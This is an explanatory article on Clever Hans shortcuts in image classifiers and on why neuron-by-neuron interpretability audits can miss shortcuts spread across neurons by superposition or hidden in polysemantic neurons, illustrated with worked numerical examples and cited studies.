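# Polysemantic neurons and the search for Clever Hans features: can a network be audited neuron by neuron?

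## What is a Clever Hans feature, and how does a neuron-by-neuron audit look for one?

A Clever Hans feature, or shortcut, is a property of the input that a neural network relies on even though it correlates with the right answer only by coincidence. The network does well on test data from the same source as its training data, where the coincidence still holds, but it can fail badly on other data.

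The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at shows in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that questioners unknowingly changed their posture and facial expression slightly as the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped at the change.

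*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and found that one relied on a similar shortcut. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carry a source tag, a photographer's watermark near the edge of the image, and this classifier recognised horses mainly by that tag. Its score for "horse" fell when the researchers cut the tag out. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from car to horse. This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that pools statistics from small patches of the image, rather than a neural network. The neural network in the comparison gave almost the same output with or without the tag, but it had a different shortcut that took longer to find.

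*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes spurious correlations in the data from shortcuts in the model. A correlation is spurious if it links the correct label to a feature that people don't consider relevant to the task. It can exist before any model is trained, as the watermark in the photographs did. A model has a shortcut only if it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Which features count as spurious therefore depends on what people want from the model. The lake behind a bird is a spurious cue for someone sorting pictures into waterbirds and landbirds, but for someone sorting the same pictures by habitat, the lake is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one.

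*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes features by how a model uses them. Bird feeders, for example, are common in the hummingbird pictures of ImageNet, a standard dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which makes the feeder a correlated feature. It becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for "hummingbird", and harmful when a feeder without a hummingbird is enough to produce that answer. The researchers collected pictures of feeders without hummingbirds from the web, and four ImageNet classifiers classified them as hummingbirds, including some pictures of bees on a feeder, although bees have their own class. A feature that is spurious but not harmful is less clearly a fault, since people use context too. In either case, an auditor has to show that the network's answer depends on feeders, not just that the network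 registers them.

### Why explanations of single images can miss a shortcut

The usual way to find out what a classifier relied on is to explain one prediction at a time with a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the score, so a bright region in the heatmap is one that contributed a lot, and in the horse pictures that region was the tag.

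Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that the two common kinds of explanation both depend on what the investigator expects. Heatmaps are detailed, but there may be a million of them, and someone with a sharp eye and knowledge of the subject has to open the right one and notice the shortcut. Investigators can also test the whole model for a concept, for instance with a concept activation vector (a direction in the network's activations, fitted with examples that do and do not contain the concept). This scales better, but the investigator must name the concept beforehand, so nobody tests for a shortcut they don't suspect.

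In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test whether heatmaps would reveal them. They trained the classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on dog photographs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class. They counted a model as reliant on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. For hand X-rays with the tag, the four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the reliant model, but they still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on a model that ignored the tag. On the dog photographs the two ranges largely overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for the reliant model and 0.73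 to 0.81 for the other. So a heatmap can highlight a tag that the model doesn't use. And if the auditor looks only at images without the tag, no heatmap can point to it.

The same team asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Without any explanation, the median for the model that relied on a shortcut was 4. Among people who had no warning about possible shortcuts, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, the midpoint of the scale. Among people with a warning, only the concept-based explanation lowered it to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the team's conclusion, arguing that some explanations of this type may work for unknown shortcuts. Cues with no particular location, such as a blur or a rotation, are a separate problem because a heatmap shows where something is. Adebayo and colleagues had the least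 success with the blur, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that heatmap-style methods can miss sensitivity to geometric transformations.

One remedy is to let a program sort the heatmaps first. In Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced together with the horse finding, a clustering algorithm groups the heatmaps for a class by similarity, and a person inspects the groups instead of every image. The horse pictures fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The method also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The software had padded the borders of pictures to make them square. On aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane.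 The researchers had missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. However, Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that Spectral Relevance Analysis works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images break the spurious pattern.

### Shortcuts that come before the task

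Heatmaps of class scores, sorted or not, need a class to explain. Many image systems now start from an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (its representation), which other people then use for their own tasks. The encoder can already contain a shortcut, as Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues showed in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

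Their main case is PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical images. The team trained a simple classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using a large hospital collection without COVID cases and a smaller, more mixed collection from GitHub. The classifier's accuracy, balanced between the two classes, was 88.6%. It got every hospital image right but wrongly labeled as positive 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub images (10 of only 25 in the test set). To find the cause, the researchers examined why the encoder itself gave two COVID-positive X-rays similar representations. They used a version of relevance propagation that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of image regions. Much of the similarity came from text annotations that appeared on both X-rays.

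The team also found that CLIP, the general-purpose OpenAI encoder on which PubMedCLIP builds, relies on text in images. CLIP learns by matching images to captions, and text in a picture often helps predict its caption. CLIP represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. When the researchers pasted that logo onto every truck picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two encoders with other training methods, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the truck itself. Any model built on CLIP inherits this reliance on text, whatever its task, which is a good reason to inspect the representation as a whole before there are any predictions to explain.

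### The audit, step by step

The most direct way to inspect a representation is to go through its neurons. Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, called the layer's activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of that list. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position of the image, so the whole output of one filter, called a channel, counts as one neuron. A neuron-level audit searches for shortcuts by inspecting and labeling these neurons one at a time. Singla and Feizi (2021) carried out a large audit of this kind in *Salient ImageNet*.

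The auditor first chooses a layer. Singla and Feizi took the last one before the class scores, in a network whose training had made it robust to small malicious changes in the pixels, because earlier work had found the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. The layer has 2,048 neurons. With 1,000 classes that makes about two million combinations of neuron and class, far too many to look at, so they ranked the neurons for each class by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the output. In this layer the calculation is simple. The score for class *i* is a weighted sum of the neurons plus a constant, so the average contribution of neuron *j* is

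importance(*i*, *j*) = (mean activation of *j* on images that the network assigns to *i*) × (weight from *j* to the score for *i*).

They kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, 1,160 pairs in all.

For each neuron, the auditor then collects its top-activating images, the ones to which it responds most strongly. Singla and Feizi used five per pair, all from the class in question, with heatmaps of the regions that activated the neuron. They also included a feature visualisation, an image optimised to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, which helps when the photographs are ambiguous. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the visualisation showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

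Five crowd workers then labelled each pair by deciding whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background. If most of them chose a separate object or background, the neuron was labelled spurious for that class. This flagged 160 of the 1,160 pairs, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. A vision-language model can write the labels instead, which makes it practical to cover a whole layer, but its labels would be based on the same few images. Singla and Feizi also warn that the method may not find cues such as gender, which neither a heatmap nor a visualisation can show.

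A flagged label is only a suspicion, so the auditor should test it on images with and without the cue. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image with the cue than to a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With 100 watermarked and 100 clean images there are 10,000 pairs, and if the neuron responds more strongly to the watermarked image in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. If all the watermarked images show horses and the clean ones don't, a neuron that only detects horses will also score close to 1, so it is safer to compare the same images with and without a pasted watermark, as in the Ferrari experiment.

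Even a perfect AUROC shows only that the neuron responds to the cue. To test whether the network uses that response, the auditor ablates the neuron by setting it to zero, or to some neutral value, and runs the images again. Kauffmann and colleagues did this in CLIP with a group of channels, the ones in an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with the pasted logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, while accuracy on the original pictures hardly changed (85.0% to 85.2%). That is good evidence that those channels carried the shortcut, but it doesn't show whether an auditor could have detected the shortcut from any one of them.

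### Two assumptions

An auditor who checks neurons one by one assumes that each shortcut has its own neuron. Singla and Feizi base this assumption on earlier findings that neurons in robust networks often match visual attributes that people can name. This tendency is enough to find some shortcuts, but not to conclude that a network has none. Nothing in ordinary training makes a network keep one concept per neuron. It can just as well represent a concept as a direction, a weighted combination of neurons in which no single neuron stands out. A layer can even represent more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

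The auditor also assumes that a neuron's strongest responses show everything it does. Singla and Feizi checked part of this by extending each label from the top five images to the top 65 of the same class. A second group of workers judged that the label still held in 95% of cases. But 65 images are about 5% of a class, so the check gives little evidence about weaker responses and none about images from other classes. The assumption fails for a polysemantic neuron, which responds to two or more unrelated concepts. If such a neuron responds strongly to dogs and moderately to a watermark, its top images will all show dogs, and its label will leave out the watermark.

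Sparse autoencoders are the main proposal for avoiding both problems. A sparse autoencoder is a second model, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for a single concept, so that an auditor could examine the dictionary entries instead of the neurons.

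## How can one shortcut be spread across many neurons?

A network can rely on a shortcut without having a single neuron for it, as long as later layers add up many small responses. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to show how this arises. Each network is trained to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list of activations and then reconstruct the original list, rather than to classify anything. Because the researchers invented the features, they could read from the weights where each one was represented, which nobody can do for an ordinary image classifier.

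### Why rare features share neurons

The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high *S* means that the feature is rare, or sparse. The network multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* to get *m* activations, *h* = *Wx*, where *m* is smaller than *n*. It then restores the input with the same matrix:

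*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction for feature *i*. The vector *b* holds one adjustable constant (a bias) per feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* counts.

Suppose only feature *i* is present, with the value 1. The activations then equal *W*ᵢ, and the output for some other feature *j* is ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ), where the product measures how much the two directions overlap. This output should be 0. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU makes the output 0 even without a bias. If the overlap is small and positive, say 0.1, a bias of −0.1 cancels it. Overlap therefore does little harm when features appear one at a time. Without the ReLU, every overlap causes an error, and that version of the network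 represents only the *m* most important features, in perpendicular directions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out the smallest possible case, in which two features, each present with probability *p*, share a single activation, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The network recovers the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). It fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and it recovers neither. The expected error is 2*p*². If the network instead reserved the activation for one feature and always output zero for the other, the expected error would be *p*. Sharing is therefore better whenever *p* is below one half, and much better for rare features. At *p* = 0.01, it reduces the expected error fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002.

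Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features with two activations. When the features were common, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

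A shortcut can easily be rare in the data as a whole but useful for one class. The photographer's tag in PASCAL VOC was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and horses are one of 20 classes. If the classes were equally large and the tag appeared nowhere else, it would be on 1% of all pictures. A feature that rare can share neurons with other features with little interference, and it is still worth representing because it helps the network recognise horses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, also calls rare features natural candidates for superposition, and adds that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training favours features that reduce the loss, whether or not an auditor would call them safety-critical.

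This applies to a middle range of shortcuts. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which uses a somewhat different toy model, reports that many features get either a full dimension to themselves or none, depending on their importance. A shortcut that accounts for much of a network's accuracy might therefore get its own dimension, while one that is too rare may not be represented. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in the pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it.

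Which features share neurons also depends on which ones occur together. In the toy networks, features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never did tended to get opposite ones. If that carries over to image classifiers, the feature for a watermark on horse pictures would overlap little with those for manes and saddles, and more with those for things that are never in the same picture, such as aeroplane wings. An auditor looking for a horse shortcut would have little reason to study a neuron labelled "aeroplane wing".

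Knowing that features have overlapping directions isn't enough to work out how each feature is spread over neurons, because in this toy model anyone can rotate all the directions together without changing the network's outputs. Most layers that people audit apply a ReLU or similar function to each neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues also tested a model with this kind of layer, using ten features and five neurons. When the features were common, the five most important ones each had their own neuron. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, every feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons, so no neuron represented only one feature.

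### An illustration with 100 neurons

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and each has its own harmless feature that drives it to 5. The layer also represents a shortcut, whose direction has an entry of 0.1 for every neuron. This direction has length 1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. The layer therefore represents 101 features with 100 neurons, and the shortcut overlaps slightly with all the others.

If a picture contains the shortcut at strength 10, each neuron's activation rises by 10 × 0.1 = 1. One class's score (its logit) reads out this direction by giving every neuron a weight of 0.1. Each neuron therefore adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the logit, and the 100 neurons together add 10, which is more than enough to change the answer in most classifiers.

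The rest of the picture makes each neuron's activation vary independently, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. For simplicity, the test pictures contain none of the harmless features. When two normal distributions have the same spread, the AUROC is Φ(gap ÷ (√2 × standard deviation)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one neuron the gap is 1, so the AUROC is Φ(1 ÷ 2.83), or about 0.64, which is only a little better than chance. For the whole direction the gap is 10, but the noise still has a standard deviation of 2 because independent fluctuations largely cancel when added. The AUROC is therefore Φ(10 ÷ 2.83), which is above 0.999, so the layer as a whole separates the pictures almost perfectly.

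An auditor who goes through top-activating images will see 100 harmless features. The watermark alone raises a neuron's activation to about 1, the neuron's own feature raises it to about 5, and both together raise it to 6 on average. This gives pictures with the watermark a small advantage, but if it is on 1% of 4,000 pictures of the neuron's own feature, only about 4% of the top five images would show it. Singla and Feizi took their top images from the class under audit, where a watermark may be common, so it would appear more often. Even then, a heatmap of the neuron would mostly highlight the neuron's own feature wherever that was present.

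Ranking the neurons by attribution, with Singla and Feizi's formula, doesn't help either. If a fifth of the class's pictures contain the shortcut, it adds 0.2 to each neuron's average activation and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to its importance. If a neuron's own feature is real evidence for the class, with a weight of 0.5, and is present in half of the pictures, that feature contributes 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25, over sixty times as much. The shortcut also adds the same amount to all 100 neurons, so it can't move any of them up the ranking.

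Suppose the auditor ablates the neurons one at a time anyway. Setting one to zero reduces the shortcut's effect on the logit from 10 to 9.9, so the neuron seems unimportant. Removing the shortcut's direction from the activations eliminates all 10 and barely changes the harmless features. For example, a neuron at 5 drops to 4.95. But the auditor would have to suspect the watermark before they could find that direction.

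How badly the audit fails depends on how many neurons share the shortcut. The table shows a shortcut of strength 10 divided equally among different numbers of neurons, with the noise fixed at 2.

| Neurons that carry the shortcut | Rise in each neuron | AUROC of one neuron | Loss in logit from ablating one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | above 0.999 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.87 | 1 |
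| 25 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |

The methods fail at different points. With ten neurons, a test on watermarked and clean pictures would still flag each neuron, but the neurons' top images would show only harmless features, because the shortcut's 3.2 is less than the harmless features' 5. Top images stop showing the shortcut once it is spread across more than four neurons. This matters because top images are the part of the audit that is supposed to work even when no one already suspects a shortcut.

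The advantage of the whole direction also depends on the noise being independent across neurons. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of just 0.1, it would cancel less, and the direction's AUROC would be about 0.86, while the single neuron's would stay at 0.64.

### Other causes of the same symptom

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds most strongly to a mixture of dog noses and metal poles. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is only one possible reason for such a mixture, and the others call for different remedies.

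The features may be rotated relative to the neurons. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features, each with its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. A change of basis, which replaces the neurons with an equal number of new axes, completely undoes the rotation. A ReLU encourages features to line up with neurons, but according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a network can still represent its features as combinations of neurons in a ReLU layer.

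Networks may also store the same thing several times. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of the neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that this favours redundancy. By their formula, a code without redundancy would keep about a third of its capacity after five layers with 20% dropout (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), whereas a code that corrects errors could keep 80%. Among the image networks they trained, those with more dropout were generally more redundant.

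An auditor can deal with plain copies more easily than with the 100-neuron shortcut. Each copy can respond strongly, so its top images may well reveal the shortcut, but ablating one copy may change very little because the others still carry the same information. A change of basis can gather the copies into one axis. But Marshall and Kirchner suspect that the code in their networks was not entirely linear. If so, no change of basis would fully untangle it.

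Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows with theory and experiments that this can happen even when there are plenty of neurons for all the features. The random starting weights happen to tie two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the tie. Regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights or activations small) and noise in the neurons can each cause this. Such coincidences need not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron. With 1,000 neurons, about five pairs still would.

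A change of basis can separate two features that share one neuron if they differ in other neurons. If only the shared neuron represents them, as in the example with *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, no rotation can separate them. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear readout of *h* recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A ReLU recovers much more, so the auditor needs a separate dictionary entry for each feature and a nonlinear way to decide which one is active. The dictionary must contain overlapping directions, but it doesn't need more entries than the layer has neurons.

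In full superposition, a layer has more features than neurons, so no change of basis can give every feature its own axis. The 100-neuron layer has 101 features, but any basis for it has only 100 axes. An auditor who already knows the shortcut's direction can make it one of those axes, but listing all the features requires an overcomplete dictionary, which has more entries than there are neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn such a dictionary, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance how many entries it should have. An auditor therefore can't tell when a list of features is complete, as they could with a list of neurons.

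### The same features in another network

Another network with identical outputs could carry the 100-neuron shortcut in a single neuron. If no ReLU acts on the layer, one can reflect all its directions to swap the shortcut with the first harmless feature, then adjust the neighbouring weights to match. The shortcut then drives neuron 1 to 10 and has its full effect on the logit through that neuron, where any audit would find it. The first harmless feature now has 0.1 in every neuron, and the directions of the other 99 harmless features hardly change.

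Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether ordinary training produces such differences. They trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features, with 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and varied only the random starting weights. In the largest pair, both networks represented nearly all the features. They then compared neurons across each pair by their weights on the features both networks represented. For almost all neurons, even the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5, which shows that the networks had mixed the same features into neurons differently.

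The evidence is less direct for real image networks, because nobody has a list of their true features. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet networks that again shared an architecture but had different starting weights. They used two architectures, the convolutional network ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They reasoned that if the networks in a pair share features but arrange them differently, the entries of sparse autoencoders should match across the pair better than the neurons do. The entries did match better in the deep layer of both architectures and in the middle layer of the transformer, but the neurons matched better in the middle layer of ResNet50. They suggest that features in that layer are simpler and need less untangling, so the autoencoder's errors outweigh the benefit of using it.

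They acknowledge that they couldn't verify the arrangements directly, and that the autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of uncovering shared ones. Still, real networks might arrive at similar mixtures of features. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share neurons, and networks trained on the same data are exposed to the same correlations. Longon and colleagues also cite work in which separately trained networks had neurons with similar responses.

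Although none of these experiments involved a planted shortcut, they are reason enough not to assume that a clean audit of one training run applies to the next. A team that retrains a classifier on the same images may get the same shortcut distributed differently across neurons, so a neuron that revealed it before may now look harmless, or vice versa.

### How far the toy model reaches

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The features are independent in most of their experiments, the researchers set each feature's importance by hand, and the network only has to reconstruct its input or, in one variant, compute absolute values. They do note some similarities with real networks. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features tend to be more specific and therefore rarer. This pattern is consistent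 with superposition but doesn't by itself rule out the other causes.

In this model, a feature is also a direction whose meaning doesn't change with its strength. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 without changing their direction, and the network's classification of a cougar changed to "cheetah". So a direction may stand for a feature only within a range of strengths, and a detector that works on ordinary pictures could fail on unusual ones.

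The 100-neuron example goes further than the experiments do. An even spread over an entire layer is the worst case for an auditor, and no toy network with a ReLU on its neurons produced it. When ten features shared five neurons, each feature ended up on a pair of neurons, and by the table's arithmetic a pair would hide very little. The toy model shows that ordinary training can spread a feature over several neurons and that rarity encourages this. Only measurements in trained networks can settle how often this happens to real shortcuts, and over how many neurons.

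## How can a shortcut hide in a neuron that seems to show something harmless?

An audit can miss a shortcut even when a single neuron encodes all of it. This happens when the neuron responds more strongly to something harmless.

### A dog neuron that also detects a watermark

In a hypothetical test set of 50,000 images, 2,500 show a dog's face and 500 others carry a watermark. One neuron in the last layer before the class scores has an activation of 10 for a dog's face, 4 for the watermark and 0 for everything else. The 100 images that activate it most all show dogs, so an auditor labels it "dog face". The first watermarked image ranks 2,501st, so an auditor who checked the top 5% of the dataset would still see only dogs.

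This neuron has a weight of 0.8 to the "carton" logit. A watermark adds 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 to that logit, which multiplies the odds of "carton" against another class by about 25. A dog's face would add 8, and the network would confuse dogs with cartons, but a second neuron prevents this. It responds with 4 to dogs' faces and with 0 to watermarks, and its weight to the carton logit is −2, so it cancels the 8.

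| Image | Dog neuron | Second neuron | Change in the carton logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 10 | 4 | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| Watermark | 4 | 0 | 3.2 − 0 = 3.2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron's top images also show only dogs. An auditor who studies both neurons finds two dog detectors whose effects on "carton" cancel, and correctly concludes that dogs don't matter for cartons, but misses the effect of the watermark, which nothing cancels.

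This shortcut is much easier to confirm than one that many neurons share. The neuron's AUROC for the watermark is about 0.95, because the neuron responds more strongly to a watermarked image than to any clean image without a dog, and about 95% of clean images have no dog. Ablating the neuron removes the whole 3.2. But an auditor would only run these tests after suspecting a watermark, and the label "dog face" gives no reason to suspect one.

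The example assumes that no image contains both a dog and the watermark. If the watermark were as common on dogs as on everything else, about 25 images would have both. If the two responses add up, those images would score 14 and rank first, where an attentive auditor might notice what they share. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended to give overlapping directions to features that never occurred together, so a neuron whose two concepts never appear in the same image is a realistic worry.

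### Ranking within a class, and ranking by attribution

Suppose 50 of the images show cartons and 20 of those have the watermark. An auditor who ranks only the carton images by the dog neuron's response will find all 20 watermarked ones at the top, because there are no dogs to outrank them.

Singla and Feizi's procedure ranks images this way, so it could catch this shortcut. Popular labelling tools often rank the whole dataset instead. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), the automatic labeller MILAN uses a neuron's top 15 images, and another labeller, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100 in one of its settings. Both would label this neuron a dog detector.

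Attribution helps the auditor pick the dog neuron for inspection. Suppose another neuron responds with 5 to the brown surface of every carton, but its weight for the carton class is only 0.05. The brown-surface neuron has a much higher average activation on cartons, 5 against 1.6 for the dog neuron (20 × 4 ÷ 50). But the dog neuron ranks first by attribution, with 1.28 (1.6 × 0.8) against 0.25 (5 × 0.05). Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, criticise interpretation methods for assuming that a neuron's importance shows in the size of its activation, and here that assumption would lead the auditor to the wrong neuron. A "dog" neuron near the top of the attribution list for "carton" should also make the auditor suspicious before they open any images.

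Attribution doesn't automatically fix the ranking of images, though. The weight from the dog neuron to the carton logit is the same for every image, so multiplying by it leaves their order unchanged. Dog images score 8 and watermark images score 3.2, so the top 100 are dogs again.

To change the order, the auditor can measure how much the neuron affects the network's answer. On a typical dog picture, "carton" might be 12 logits behind the winning class, with a probability of less than 0.00001, so ablating the neuron can barely lower it. On a picture where the watermark breaks a tie between "carton" and one other class, ablation lowers the probability of "carton" from 96% to 50%. The auditor can rank all 50,000 images by this drop without needing class labels, and the watermarked ones come first.

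Ranking within a class works less well when the harmless concept is typical of that class. If a neuron responded to both horses' manes and a photographer's tag, nearly every horse picture would activate it strongly. The tag might push some pictures up the ranking, but the auditor would see manes in all of them. The auditor could also miss a very rare shortcut. If only one carton in 50 had the watermark, the dog neuron's average contribution to "carton" would be 0.064, so the neuron would probably not make a shortlist of five.

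### Mixed neurons in real networks

Researchers have documented many neurons that respond to unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper rules out a subtle property that cats and cars share, because the feature visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports more such neurons in ResNet-50. The images that activate one neuron most strongly are a mix of lipsticks and boars. For another neuron, they show white spots, some on dark round objects and some on birds' wings.

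These neurons mix concepts, but they aren't examples of hidden shortcuts. Nobody has shown that ResNet-50 mistakes boars for lipsticks because of the shared neuron, and neither concept is an illegitimate cue. The researchers could also see the concepts in the neurons' strongest responses. A search through top images finds neurons whose concepts are about equally strong but misses those with one strong and one weak concept, so we can't use these examples to estimate how common the dog-and-watermark case is.

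Even much more careful work doesn't rule out a weak second concept. Olah and colleagues collected seven kinds of evidence that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, including synthetic images, rotated photographs and a handmade reimplementation of the weights. They still couldn't exclude the possibility that something else activates these neurons, though they concluded that it would have to be rare or cause a weaker response. A watermark that appears on 1% of images and causes 40% of the maximum response would meet both conditions.

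The closest documented case comes from Oikarinen and Weng, who plotted everything that activates one neuron in the last block of ResNet-50. They found snow and skiing at high activations but dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on the top images would cover only snow. This isn't a shortcut either, and the two concepts may be more related than they look, since sled dogs work in snow. But it shows that a real neuron can respond strongly to one concept and more weakly to another.

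The same researchers measured how much these lower responses matter. They ablated each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the accuracy and the loss changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For the average neuron, the top 100 images accounted for 1.5% of the total change, and the top 10% of images for 31%. An image in the top 100 therefore matters about eight times as much as an average one, but nearly all of a neuron's effect happens on images that auditors don't look at. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so thousands of tiny effects can add up to more than a few large ones, and much of the remaining 98.5% may be too diffuse to name.

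*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examined the same issue by masking one part of a neuron's activation range at a time. It found that masking lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest one, though some ranges had no specific concept attached. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), which uses the same method, also reports that networks use several ranges of a neuron's activation and that these ranges have different labels.

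An auditor can miss a concept because it is rare, even when the neuron responds to it strongly. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a neuron in the language model GPT2-small that has a common behaviour and a rare one, with examples of the common one almost 50 times as frequent. Someone who reads a few dozen examples could easily conclude that the neuron detects only the common behaviour.

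### Describing the whole range

An obvious response is to label the neuron from all its activations. Oikarinen and Weng's method describes each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. One description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method estimates how likely each concept is to appear in each image, then chooses the concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activations across the dataset. To test the description, the researchers use it to predict activations on new images and correlate the predictions with the real activations.

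This is a clear improvement on a label from 15 images, but it can still miss a rare shortcut. In the dog-and-watermark example, the description "dog face" alone predicts the neuron's activations with a correlation of 0.98. Its predictions are off by 4 on each of the 500 watermarked images, but those images are only 1% of the data, and the dogs account for nearly all the variation. A label can therefore score high on the whole range and still omit the shortcut. The program would add "watermark" only if that word were in its list of candidate concepts and the small gain in accuracy exceeded its threshold for adding another term.

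Looking at images sampled from several levels of activation may be more effective. In the example, any band from 3 to 5 would contain only watermarked images. Real neurons are messier because many weak responses fill the lower range. Oikarinen and Weng cite earlier work in which people understood a neuron's highest activations, but their understanding declined quickly as the range widened.

### Why feature visualisation doesn't settle it

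A feature visualisation of the dog neuron would mostly show dogs. It could also contain a watermark, since a dog with a watermark would score 14, but an auditor can't rely on the watermark appearing. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a visualisation of a mixed neuron may show only one concept, or blend several into an image that is harder to interpret.

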